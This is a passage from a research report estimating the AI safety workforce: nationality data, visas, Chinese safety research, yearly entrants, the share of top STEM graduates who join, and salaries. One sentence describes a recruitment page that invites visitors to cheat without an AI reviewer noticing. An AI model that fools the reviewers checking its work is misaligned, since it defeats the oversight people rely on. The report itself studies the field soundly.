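| MATS | 2025 | Former fellows | Alumni who chose to answer | 123 | About 25% |
| *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* | 2024 | Alignment researchers | Forum posts | About 125 | Unknown |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 2025 | AI professionals, some in safety | 1,090 emails | About 109 | 10% |
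| AI Safety Support | 2021 | People interested in AI safety | Shared as widely as possible | 120 on one question | Unknown |

None of these surveys has a usable breakdown by nationality. Cameron Berg of AE Studio said the company had asked about geography to some extent but had mostly left it out of the write-up. The anonymised answers are public, so someone could still extract the geographic data, but with 125 respondents, most countries would have only a handful.

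### Four meanings of "country"

A researcher's country can mean where they hold citizenship, took their first degree, lived when they applied, or work. Suppose an Indian citizen takes her first degree in Singapore, applies to a fellowship while doing a doctorate in Germany, and then accepts a job in London. She counts toward India, Singapore, Germany or the United Kingdom, depending on the measure. If she publishes a paper during the doctorate, it adds to Germany's total in a count of papers.

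MATS says Kidd completed a physics PhD at the University of Queensland and then did alignment research for an initiative at Stanford. He now leads MATS. A count by doctoral university would put him in Australia, but a count by workplace would probably put him in the United States.

In the United States, classifying entrants by where they studied can give a very different result from classifying them by citizenship. Nearly half of the people who complete AI-relevant PhDs there are not US citizens, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025). If a safety organisation hired only from American doctoral programmes, about half of its US-educated staff could be foreign citizens.

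MATS has published figures on its applicants' gender and race, but these figures don't show which countries applicants come from. An applicant who identifies as Asian could be a citizen of the United States, China or Singapore. The race data for winter 2025–26 also have many gaps.

### Location, visas and stipends

The largest employers and best-known fellowships are concentrated in a few expensive places. The five largest technical entries in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* all have their main offices in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and together they account for about 180 of the 600 technical FTEs. MATS, Astra, LASR Labs and ARENA also run in these two areas. Brussels is the main exception, because the European Commission's AI Office is there.

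A fellowship that pays for travel and housing can draw people from many more countries. For winter 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and covers housing, food, travel and the cost of a US exchange-visitor (J-1) visa. If the programme lasts the usual 12 weeks, the stipend is $1,600 a week. Someone without savings could afford to take part, but someone with children or a mortgage elsewhere might not be able to.

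Foreign applicants can face immigration problems that money doesn't solve. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS advertised immigration support for its Berkeley office but not for London. An applicant who needed a visa might therefore have found it easier to accept a place in Berkeley, even if the most suitable mentor was in London. For the winter 2027 programme, offers go out in early to mid-November and work starts on 19 January, so a foreign fellow has about ten weeks to get a visa and move.

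A foreign fellow who completes those ten weeks may face the same visa problem again when looking for a job. MATS doesn't employ its fellows, who receive grants from a third party, according to Kidd. To stay in the country, a foreign fellow may need an employer that is willing and able to sponsor a work visa, which small nonprofits may find harder than Google or Anthropic do. There seem to be no published figures on how many fellows turn down places or leave the field because of visas.

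### Where leading AI researchers come from

The data on where AI researchers in general come from are much better. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to help study more than 10,000 of those authors, about 40% of the total.

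The study continues a series by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo wanted to establish where top researchers come from, where they work and what career paths they take. In the series, "origin" means the country of a person's undergraduate degree. In an earlier analysis of researchers from NeurIPS 2019, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this "a rough proxy for country of origin". This measure misclassifies anyone who went abroad for a first degree, such as an Indian citizen who studied in Singapore.

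China leads by origin and, since the previous edition, has overtaken the United States as a place of work:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers with a first degree from the country, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Share of researchers working in the country, 2022 | 27% | 46% |
| Share of researchers working in the country, 2025 | 41% | 34% |
| Share of the country's graduates who work there, 2025 | 69% | 89% |
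| Net gain or loss of researchers in the 2025 sample | −1,729 | +2,145 |

China's share by origin rose from 46% in 2022 to 57% in 2025. More of those graduates now stay in China than in 2022, when 57% did. Ma and Yang attribute this to China's growing AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, particularly for Chinese graduate students in STEM. Researchers moving between the two countries still mostly go to the United States. About 30 researchers of Chinese origin work there for every researcher of American origin in China.

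Europe keeps 60% of its graduates and has become slightly more attractive as a workplace since 2022. But ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the ranking of top institutions, which Peking University now leads. India's share of researchers by origin fell by two percentage points, and a smaller share of Indian graduates now work in the United States. No Indian institution appeared in the ranking in either year.

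A separate count for The Economist found that half of the presenting researchers at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The 57% figure is for undergraduate degrees rather than career starts, so the difference is unsurprising.

NeurIPS authors are a selective group, but calling all 25,677 of them "elite" is an overstatement. A student who ran one experiment for a ten-author paper counts as much as the person who had the idea. A country's share also rises if its teams list more authors per paper, even if they don't publish more papers. The sample omits people whose companies keep their work secret, which probably makes American companies look less important than they are.

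### Are people educated in China and India scarcer in safety?

Carnegie's figures suggest how many people educated in China one would expect to find at safety organisations elsewhere. Of all the researchers in the study, 57% took their first degree in China, and 31% of that group work abroad. Since 59% of all the researchers work outside China, the expected share is:

57% × 31% ÷ 59% = 30%

If safety organisations outside China recruited from the same people as other AI employers, about three in ten of their technical researchers would have a first degree from a Chinese university. A share of 10% would be strong evidence that these graduates are scarce in safety work, but a share of 25% would not. No published source gives the actual share, but most safety organisations are small enough that someone could work it out from public profiles.

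Carnegie's sample could also be used to test whether Chinese and Indian graduates are less likely to write safety papers. About 6% of papers at the leading machine learning conferences in 2025 were on safety. At NeurIPS, that would be around 350 papers, with perhaps 600 of their authors in the sample. The test would compare where those 600 took their first degrees with where everyone else in the sample did. It would include researchers who work in China or at universities, whom the staff lists mostly miss.

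Attitudes to AI risk seemed to differ by place of education in 2022, which is one reason to expect somewhat fewer entrants educated in Europe or Asia. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examined a survey of machine learning researchers from June to August of that year. Respondents with North American undergraduate degrees gave a significantly higher probability that human-level AI would turn out badly than those who had studied in Europe or Asia, and they tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. But the survey covered researchers in general and did not measure how many changed careers, and opinion may have moved a long way since.

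Recruitment probably has a larger effect. Many newcomers find the field through English-language courses, forums and fellowships. None of the organisations whose staff answered AE Studio's survey is based in China or India, as one would expect from a survey advertised on two English-language forums. McAleese's list also omitted Chinese groups, so both sources would show few people working in China even if there were many.

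Language is a weaker explanation for India, where researchers commonly publish in English. India awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers, so the potential supply is large. Carnegie's results suggest that few of those graduates reach NeurIPS compared with graduates in China. India's small presence in AI safety might therefore be due entirely to its small presence in leading AI research, but there are too few data to tell.

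### Counts of safety researchers in China

Nobody appears to have published a headcount for China. The best regular figures are paper counts from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It found 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up 58% from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly totals can jump with conference deadlines, so two months aren't enough to establish a growth rate.

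A year at the April rate would yield 684 papers. If Chinese safety papers had the same ratio of authors to papers as Roytburg and Miller's collection, about 2,200 people would have written them. If the proportion of repeat authors were also the same, about 480 of those people would have written more than one. Both ratios come from six years of papers on safety and ethics, so these figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Even the lower figure isn't far below McAleese's 600 technical FTEs for the rest of the world, but many of the Chinese authors would be students or academics who spend only part of their time on safety.

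*China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that China had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. If, for illustration, 1% of them worked on safety, counting China properly could add up to 520 people to a worldwide total.

Chinese safety research takes place mainly inside larger institutions, so it is hard to find on lists of specialist organisations. Concordia's review of developments after October 2023 identified 11 key research groups, most of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed institute whose main purpose is to support China's AI industry. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that it has produced work highly relevant to safety, including OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform with some safety tests. A list limited to organisations that describe themselves as working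 on AI safety would omit the lab.

In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that little had been publicly reported about it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers the same year, called such efforts in China "zygotic". In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department.

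Companies' publications are a particularly poor guide to their staff. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6% (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Nine of those 31 models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many safety employees they have. McAleese's method, which estimates the size of a company's safety team partly from its publications, would put most of these companies close to zero.

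Translation also makes the field harder to define, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a list of priorities published in April 2026 by TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. The list included safety for AI agents alongside data security and the protection of personal information. A Chinese count of people in AI *anquan* could therefore include many whom McAleese would leave out. A count based on the English term "AI safety" could miss people who do the same work as his researchers under another name.

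Chinese experts have discussed the risks of AI for years without much notice abroad. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* drew mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences that were not promoted in English. Some of the speakers may have wanted to appear far-sighted, and giving a speech about AI risk doesn't show that someone has a research career in the field. Still, an English-language search can miss a lot of this discussion. Information flows more easily into China than out of it. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a 2025 government-linked report on AI safety and security that cites research from a German institute.

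## How many enter each year, and what share of top STEM graduates that is

Nobody publishes a count of the people who enter AI safety each year, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of top STEM graduates who do, so both have to be calculated from other figures. A reasonable working estimate is about 500 entrants a year, within a range of roughly 340 to 1,400. Combined with official degree statistics, this suggests that a little under 1% of top-percentile STEM graduates in the United States enter the field. The true share could easily be a quarter of that or more than double it, mostly because no one knows how many entrants are in the top percentile.

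### Entrants implied by staff counts

The number of people who enter a field in a year equals its net growth plus the number who leave. The 2025 staff count was about 1,100 FTEs. The field would gain 231 FTEs over the next twelve months if it grew at 21%, the fitted annual rate for technical staff, or 275 at the 25% that Kidd uses. If a tenth of existing staff also left, employers would have to replace 110 FTEs, bringing the total number of entrants to between 341 and 385 FTEs.

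The correction of 50% to 100% that one reader proposed, to allow for people the count missed, would raise every figure in proportion:

| Assumption | Growth of 21% | Growth of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth on 1,100 FTEs | 231 | 275 |
| Exits of 10% added | 341 | 385 |
| Same, if the field is 50% larger than the count | 512 | 578 |
| Same, if the field is twice as large as the count | 682 | 770 |

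The evidence for such a large correction was weak, so 770 is better treated as an upper limit for these growth rates than as an estimate. The growth rate is also uncertain, with reconstructions of the whole field ranging from 17% to 52% a year between 2022 and 2025. If 10% of people leave each year, and with no correction for uncounted people, 17% growth gives 297 entrants a year and 52% gives 682.

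These figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so the number of people is somewhat higher. If new workers spent an average of 80% of their time on safety, 341 FTEs would be 426 people.

### How many people leave

The 10% exit rate is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured how many people leave AI safety each year. The departures that made the news are a poor guide to the overall rate.

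The best-known departures were at OpenAI in 2024. After Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in May, Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more people left, including co-founder John Schulman. But Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit on the 2025 staff list. All three stayed in the field, at least at first.

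Closures raise the same problem. According to the 2025 staff list, three technical groups with a combined 25 FTEs, about 4% of the technical total, closed in 2024. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research programme, though the institute continued its advocacy.

MATS's placement rate gives a rough upper limit for one group. In autumn 2025, about 80% of the fellows who had finished before 2025 were working in the field. Suppose that they had finished two years earlier on average, and that every one of them had found a safety job straight away. Losing 10.6% of them each year would leave 80% after two years:

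(1 − 0.106)² = 0.80

Some fellows never found a safety job, so the yearly exit rate among those who did was probably lower. But MATS is selective, and people with less support or shorter grants may leave faster. A yearly exit rate of 10% is plausible for the field, but so are 5% and 15%.

The error matters less than one might expect, because each five-percentage-point increase in the exit rate adds only 55 entrants to the estimate. A rate of 5% gives 286 to 330 entrants, and a rate of 20% gives 451 to 495. The method also misses anyone who enters and leaves between two annual counts, such as a researcher whose six-month grant isn't renewed.

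### Entrants implied by fellowships

The other method starts from the estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Some people do more than one, so suppose that 70% of the places represent different people, and that 50% to 80% of those people then find work in the field:

2,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 700

2,500 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1,400

The 70% is a cautious guess. Clay's profiles suggest about 82 people for every 100 places, but they probably leave out some fellowships. Using 82% would raise the range to 820–1,640. MATS reports the upper placement rate. The lower rate is close to the 49% of former MATS fellows who had alignment jobs or internships when MATS surveyed them in 2024.

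The range of 700 to 1,400 is about two to four times the 341 to 385 from the uncorrected staff count. Timing explains very little of the gap. The staff count dates from September 2025 and the fellowship total covers 2026, but at growth of 21% to 25% a year, the field would have been only 6% or 7% larger by January 2026. That would raise the staff-count estimate to between 360 and 410.

The definition of an entrant matters more. If the fellowship itself counted as a funded research post, all 1,400 to 1,750 people would be entrants, whatever they did next.

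The gap most likely exists because the average fellowship places a much smaller share of its participants than MATS does. The fellowships would need to place only 19% to 28% of their participants to produce 341 to 385 entrants. If the field is twice as large as the count, they would need to place 39% to 55%. The two methods can therefore agree only if the undercount is near its maximum and the placement rate is near the bottom of its range.

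People who enter without a fellowship widen the gap. A machine learning engineer whom Anthropic hires directly counts toward staff growth but isn't in the fellowship records. If half of all entrants came in without a fellowship, the fellowship method would imply 1,400 to 2,800 entrants a year, more than the field's entire staff in September 2025. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to think the placement rates are too high.

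The estimate of 500 entrants a year is a judgement. It corresponds to a field about 50% larger than the staff count, or to fellowships that place about a third of their participants. It includes non-technical entrants, who may have studied law or politics.

### American STEM degrees

Calculating the share also requires the number of graduates. The best current figures for the United States are in *STEM Talent*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. American institutions awarded 793,867 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2024, along with 289,091 master's degrees and 45,929 research doctorates.

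The agency's definition of science and engineering includes psychology and the social sciences, which together account for 307,034 of the bachelor's degrees. Removing them leaves 486,833. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, uses a narrower definition of STEM that also excludes agriculture. The newest NCES figures used here cover the academic year 2021–22 (NCES, 2023).

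| Definition of the US graduate pool | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates | 1% of bachelor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering, 2024 | 793,867 | 289,091 | 45,929 | 7,939 |
| Without psychology and social sciences, 2024 | 486,833 | 220,995 | 36,561 | 4,868 |
| NCES's STEM fields, 2021–22 | 435,506 | 139,944 | 32,321 | 4,355 |
| Computing, engineering, mathematics and physical sciences, 2024 | 283,535 | 162,720 | 21,645 | 2,835 |

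NCES also gives a grand total of 789,264 STEM awards at all levels, including 96,637 certificates below bachelor's level and 84,856 associate's degrees, which normally take two years. Its closeness to the 793,867 in the first row is a coincidence. Adding up the levels doesn't give a number of people, because someone who earns a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate is counted three times over the years.

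Bachelor's graduates are the best pool for calculating this share, because almost everyone with a higher degree also has a bachelor's. Their number has also been much steadier. Between 2014 and 2024, bachelor's degrees in science and engineering rose by 17%, while master's degrees rose by 77%. Computing master's degrees rose from about 25,000 to about 91,000, largely because of students from abroad. The top 1% of computing master's graduates therefore grew from about 250 people to 910, without any change in how strong the students were.

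NCSES found that international enrolment in science and engineering master's courses fell by 24% between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. Once those smaller classes graduate, the share of top master's graduates who enter AI safety could rise even if the number of entrants stays the same.

### Degrees relevant to AI

A pool that includes botanists and civil engineers may be too wide. To narrow it, the White House Council of Economic Advisers reviewed the 2,320 detailed fields in the 2022 federal degree data and judged 154 of them relevant to AI, either to software or to hardware such as chips and data centres. About 42% of the degrees in those 154 fields were in engineering, 37% in computing, 14% in mathematics and statistics, and 4% in the physical sciences.

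The last row of the table above covers those four groups and is a rough estimate of this pool. It is too large because it includes many fields that the economists excluded, such as astronautical engineering and palaeontology. But their own list is also broader than this report needs, since 45% of the degrees were relevant only to hardware. For example, it includes welding engineering technology, and few welding engineers are likely to consider a career in interpretability.

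The narrowest labels, by contrast, cover too few people. American universities awarded 1,484 doctorates in "computer science" in 2022 and only 205 in "artificial intelligence", so the top 1% of the artificial intelligence group is two people.

### The EU, China, India and the United Kingdom

*More and more women are graduating from university in the EU* (Magenta, 2026) puts the number of EU graduates in all subjects at 4.5 million in 2024. STEM graduates are usually reported as a ratio to the young population. Eurostat's *Tertiary education statistics* (2024) gives 23.0 STEM graduates for every 1,000 people aged 20 to 29 in 2022. With about 47 million people of that age in the EU, this comes to nearly 1.1 million graduates. The European Commission's *Comparative report* gives 14.3 per 1,000 people aged 20 to 34, which implies about the same total.

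A third estimate is slightly higher, at 1.2 million STEM graduates. The European Commission's *Boosting STEM participation in tertiary education* puts the STEM share of current students at 26.9%, and this estimate applies that share to the 4.5 million graduates. It would be too high if STEM students take longer to finish or are more likely to drop out than other students.

These totals include every level from short vocational courses to doctorates. Bachelor's students make up 59.5% of EU students. If they make up the same share of STEM graduates, the EU awards around 650,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year, and the top 1% is about 6,500 people. Course length also distorts comparisons between countries. France had 885,900 graduates in 2022 and Germany had 636,700, although Germany had more students. Eurostat suggests that shorter French courses may be part of the reason.

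China awarded nearly six times as many science and engineering bachelor's degrees as the United States in 2022, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The comparison leaves out biology, so the US total was probably about 300,000. That would put China's total at up to 1.8 million and its top 1% at up to 18,000 people. India also awards more of these degrees than the United States.

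For doctorates, NCSES has comparable counts by country. The table leaves out the social and behavioural sciences:

| Country | Year | Doctorates | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2022 | 50,970 | 510 |
| United States | 2023 | 34,912 | 349 |
| India | 2021 | 16,693 | 167 |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | 12,863 | 129 |
| Germany | 2023 | 12,426 | 124 |

China's lead over the United States depends heavily on which fields are counted. It is 46% in this table, 18% with the social sciences added, and 99% in the narrower set of fields the White House economists used. Any comparison between the two countries' shares will shift by a similar amount.

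### Calculating the share

The share of a country's top-percentile graduates who enter AI safety is:

share = (entrants × fraction educated in the country × fraction in the top percentile) ÷ (1% of the country's graduates)

In round numbers, a country with 500,000 STEM graduates a year has 5,000 in its top 1%. If 500 people enter AI safety each year, 40% of them graduated there, and half of those were in the top 1%, then 100 of the 5,000 enter the field, or 2%.

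The official American figure of 486,833 bachelor's degrees is close to this round number, so using it barely changes the answer. The assumption that half the entrants are top-percentile STEM graduates is more doubtful. Only about 55% of the field is technical staff. If new entrants divide the same way and few of the non-technical ones have STEM degrees, about 90% of technical entrants would have to be top-percentile STEM graduates, which is unlikely even if employers are very selective.

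A lower value of 20% seems safer. It would still mean that more than a third of technical entrants come from the top 1% of graduates, which is about 36 times their share of the pool. The result is 40 people out of 4,868:

(500 × 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ 4,868 = 0.8%

No source gives the 40% or the 20%. The next table starts from this case and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range tried | Resulting share |
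|---|---|---|
| Entrants a year | 340 to 1,400 | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| Fraction with a US bachelor's degree | 20% to 60% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Fraction in the top percentile | 5% to 50% | 0.2% to 2.1% |
| Size of the graduate pool | 793,867 to 283,535 | 0.5% to 1.4% |

The result varies tenfold depending on the fraction of entrants in the top percentile, and three- or fourfold depending on each of the other inputs. Knowing how strong the entrants are would therefore help more than better staff counts.

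If 500 technical staff enter each year and 40% of them were educated in the United States, the share of top-percentile American STEM graduates who enter is between 0.02% and 2.3%. The lower limit assumes that employers choose technical staff at random from all STEM graduates, so only 1% of those staff are in the top percentile and top graduates enter at the same rate as everyone else. The upper limit assumes that every technical entrant is in the top percentile. Raising the inputs to 1,400 entrants and 60% educated in the United States increases the upper limit to 9.5%. So on any reasonable set of assumptions, at least nine in ten of the strongest American STEM graduates do not enter the field.

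Shares for other countries are more speculative. If 20% of entrants have a first degree from the EU, and a fifth of those are in the top percentile, then 20 of about 6,500 top-percentile graduates enter, or 0.3%. If 5% have a first degree from China, the same method gives five out of 18,000, or 0.03%, but this probably misses many people who enter the field inside China, because the staff lists include only a few Chinese groups. The British share might be the highest, because London has several large employers and the country is small. If Britain awards 100,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year, its top percentile is 1,000 people, and 20 British-educated entrants from that group would be 2%. If it awards 200,000, they would be 1%.

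The same calculation works for doctorates if both the entrants and the pool are limited to people who have one. About 15% of MATS fellows have a PhD. If that is also true of entrants, 75 of the 500 have one. If 40% of those 75 earned it in the United States, and a fifth of that group are in the top percentile, then six of the 366 people in the pool enter the field, or 1.6%. The original 40 entrants shouldn't be divided by 366, which would give 11%, because most of them have no doctorate.

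Foreign students also affect the doctoral figure far more than the bachelor's figure. In 2024, people on temporary visas earned about 6% of American bachelor's degrees in science and engineering but 61% of doctorates in computing. NCSES found that about 73% of visa holders who earned doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023, so most remain available to American employers.

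### Entrants come from many graduating classes

People enter AI safety at all ages, with a median of 27 among MATS fellows, so 0.8% is not the chance that a top graduate of the class of 2026 goes into the field this year. Some newcomers drop out of university and others leave stable careers, according to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*. Students who drop out don't belong to any graduating class, and neither do researchers hired straight from high school, as the White House Council of Economic Advisers says OpenAI has done.

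If ten of the 40 top-percentile American entrants graduated this year, 20 in the previous five years and ten before that, the share of this year's top graduates who enter immediately would be ten out of 4,868, or 0.2%. This is a quarter of the figure from the formula.

If the field took in the same number of people every year, at the same ages and from classes of the same size, the formula's result would equal the share of each class that enters at some point in their careers. Demographers use the same method when they add up one year's birth rates for women of every age to estimate how many children a woman will have in her lifetime. Both estimates hold only if behaviour stays constant.

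The share of top STEM graduates who enter AI safety each year is not constant. If the number of entrants grows by 25% a year and the graduate pool grows by 3%, the pool's average rate since 2014, the yearly share doubles in about three and a half years. More than 0.8% of recent classes would then eventually enter, because more of their members would join in later years, when the yearly share is higher. If hiring slows instead, 0.8% could be too high.

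Changes in class size cause a smaller error. A 27-year-old entrant in 2024 probably graduated in about 2019, when American institutions awarded 773,662 science and engineering bachelor's degrees, only 3% fewer than in 2024. The number of master's degrees rose much more, from 205,067 in 2019 to 289,091 in 2024, so calculations for master's graduates should divide entrants by the size of the class they graduated with.

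Comparing the whole field with several classes avoids some of these problems. American institutions awarded 7.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees between 2015 and 2024. Removing psychology and the social sciences leaves roughly 4.4 million, so the top percentile of the ten classes is about 44,000 people. If the field has 1,100 people and the same 40% and 20% apply, 88 of them belong to that group:

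88 ÷ 44,000 = 0.2%

Doubling the size of the field to correct for missing staff gives 0.4%. Both this figure and the uncorrected one are slightly too high, because some people in the field graduated before 2015. They are still lower than the 0.8% from yearly entrants, as expected for a field that was much smaller a few years ago. They are more useful than the 0.8% for estimating how much of the existing top talent works on AI safety.

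### Ways of measuring the top 1%

The fraction of entrants in the top percentile of ability matters most, but every available test for measuring it identifies a different group.

Olympiad results are the clearest evidence of exceptional ability, but very few people have them. Each country can send at most six contestants a year to the International Mathematical Olympiad, whatever its population, while the top percentile of American STEM graduates contains 4,868 people. The contest also tests schoolchildren on one subject, so it misses people who developed later or never had a coach.

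Entrance scores cover more people. NCSES reports that in an American study that followed pupils who were in ninth grade in 2009, 71% of STEM students from the top fifth in school mathematics completed a STEM degree, compared with 34% of those from the bottom fifth. Scores therefore help predict who will complete a STEM degree, but the top fifth is 20 times as large as the top 1%. National tests also use different scales, and the White House economists note that there is no international test of ability in AI.

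Even perfect national tests would select groups of unequal strength in different countries. On an international mathematics test for eighth graders in 2023, Singapore averaged 605 and the United States 488. An average doesn't measure how good the best pupils are, but the top 1% in one country is unlikely to match the top 1% in another.

University prestige is easy to find on public profiles, so it is the most convenient measure and the easiest to misuse. If the most selective universities award 5% of STEM degrees and teach half of the top-percentile graduates, only one in ten of their graduates is in the top percentile. If a study then found that 60% of AI safety entrants had attended these universities, counting them all as top graduates could overstate the number several times over. Relying on prestige can also miss top graduates from other universities. The White House Council of Economic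 Advisers found that public universities awarded 73% of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and 71% of doctorates in 2022, so a list of famous private universities would leave out most of the pool.

One advantage of using doctoral admission to identify top graduates is that researchers in the field have judged the applicants. In computing, it also selects about the right number of people. Visa holders earned 61% of the 2,982 American computing doctorates in 2024. Citizens and permanent residents earned the other 1,160 or so, equal to just under 1% of the 121,836 bachelor's degrees in the subject that year. Admission is less selective in engineering, where doctorates amount to nearly 10% of bachelor's degrees. It also misses many of the strongest programmers, who never apply because companies hire them first.

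The White House economists used papers at the NeurIPS conference to identify top AI researchers. By that measure, the United States produced 90% more top researchers with doctorates than China did, from about half as many science and engineering doctorates. This comparison looks dated, because more recent NeurIPS data put China ahead when researchers are counted by where they work. Conference papers also identify people too late to measure what share of top STEM graduates enter AI safety. They cover only people who succeeded in AI research after entering it, and leave out equally able graduates who went into physics or finance.

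An organiser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote that AI safety activities there had received about five times as many applications as those on effective altruism, despite similar publicity. Around two dozen students with excellent records took part in the alignment activities, including winners and top performers in international olympiads and research competitions, and students with significant research experience. Someone at Carnegie Mellon University also reported a lot of interest in AI safety there, but gave no numbers.

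The MIT organiser was describing interest among two dozen students, and didn't report whether they took jobs in the field. Taking part could mean attending a reading group for a few weeks. The account also omits the number of equally accomplished MIT students who took no part, so it can't be used to calculate a rate even for that university. If all two dozen had entered the field in one year, they alone would have made up 0.5% of the top percentile of American STEM graduates, more than half of the 0.8% calculated above.

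A study of this kind is feasible because competition organisers publish their results and many former contestants have public profiles. Someone could look up where 3,000 past medallists from several competitions work. If 1% were in AI safety, the search would find about 30 people, though chance could put the count anywhere from about 19 to 41. That margin of roughly a third either way is much narrower than the tenfold range in the table. However, the study would leave out the larger group of graduates who are just as able but have no medal.

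### Comparison with the AI workforce

A share of about 1% would be easier to judge alongside similar figures for finance firms or AI companies, but no published source seems to measure what share of top-percentile graduates go to either. There is, however, a count of the workforce that builds AI.

CSET (2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026, less than 1% of American employment. It trained a classifier to recognise advertisements for AI development jobs, then applied the same definition to a dataset of employee profiles. The definition excludes people who only use AI tools in other jobs, so the total is much smaller than earlier counts of the AI workforce.

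The United States has about 865 AI developers for each of the 600 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff worldwide. Doubling the safety count to allow for missing staff still gives a ratio of more than 430 to one. Some people belong to both groups, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also developing it.

AI development also has far more new jobs than AI safety. CSET counted 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, a fifth of all those since 2010. If 55% of the 500 people who enter AI safety each year are technical, there were about 1,200 advertisements for each technical entrant. One vacancy can produce several advertisements and some vacancies go unfilled, so the ratio of AI development hires to technical safety entrants is probably lower.

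Demand for AI skills has also been growing faster than the supply of graduates. The White House Council of Economic Advisers found that between 2015 and 2022, advertisements for AI software jobs rose by an average of 31.7% a year, while relevant bachelor's degrees rose by 8.2% and doctorates by 2.9%. Safety organisations therefore recruit from the same pool as other employers who want more people every year. But most AI development jobs do not require someone from the top 1%, and neither dataset records how good the workers are, so AI safety could get a larger or smaller share of the strongest graduates than its size would suggest.

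## Interviews and hiring data on why few graduates reach the field

The central estimate is that more than 99% of the strongest American STEM graduates don't enter AI safety. A graduate might never hear of the field, find its concerns unconvincing, prefer other work or better pay, fail selection, or find no post or supervisor. Interviews and job adverts give fairly good evidence on selection and supervision, some on pay, and very little on whether graduates have heard of the field or find its concerns convincing.

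Each cause removes some of the people left by the one before, so the shares multiply. Suppose that half of the 4,868 top-percentile graduates have heard of the field, 30% of those think the problem is serious, 20% of those would prefer the work to their alternatives, half of those pass selection, and half of those find a post:

4,868 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 37

These shares are invented, though the result is close to the 40 entrants estimated earlier. Many other combinations would give the same result, so we can't tell from the number of entrants which cause matters most. The causes also interact. If the number of posts is fixed, telling twice as many graduates about the field would mostly lead to more rejections.

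### Graduates who never apply

Interviews with employers and job seekers can't measure how many graduates have never heard of AI safety, because everyone interviewed has heard of it. They leave out, for example, a physicist who joined a trading firm without considering the field. Job seekers also describe the obstacles they met, such as slow hiring and poor feedback, which affect only people who have already decided to apply. The interviews would be much the same if 95% of able graduates never considered the field.

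Some employers recruit as if too few people know about the field. The evaluation nonprofit METR has a recruitment page, *METR*, on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel. The page challenges visitors to either speed up code for a graphics chip or cheat without an AI reviewer noticing. It could reach strong mathematicians who don't read AI safety forums, but there are no figures on how many applied as a result.

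There is slightly more evidence that being persuaded of the risks is not enough to bring people into the field. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of a Business Insider article about METR, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing faster than people's ability to control it. That is more people than McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field, and more than three times Olson's count of safety staff at four of the companies, so most of the signatories probably do other work. They may believe they have more influence where they are, or they may like their jobs.

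Researchers could separate the early reasons graduates don't enter the field by surveying a whole graduating class, including people who went into finance or academic physics. They would ask whether respondents had heard of AI safety, whether they thought the risks were serious, and whether they had considered or applied for a job in it. If 50 of 1,000 respondents had considered one, researchers could ask those 50 what stopped them, and would know that the other 950 had never considered it.

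### Pay

Senior technical salaries at METR are now similar to those at AI companies, at least before shares and bonuses:

| Employer and role | Date | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research scientist | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, research engineer or scientist | December 2025 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, member of technical staff | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, four technical staff | Early 2025 | $450,000–$500,000 |
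| Runway, director of machine learning | 2025 | Up to $490,000 |

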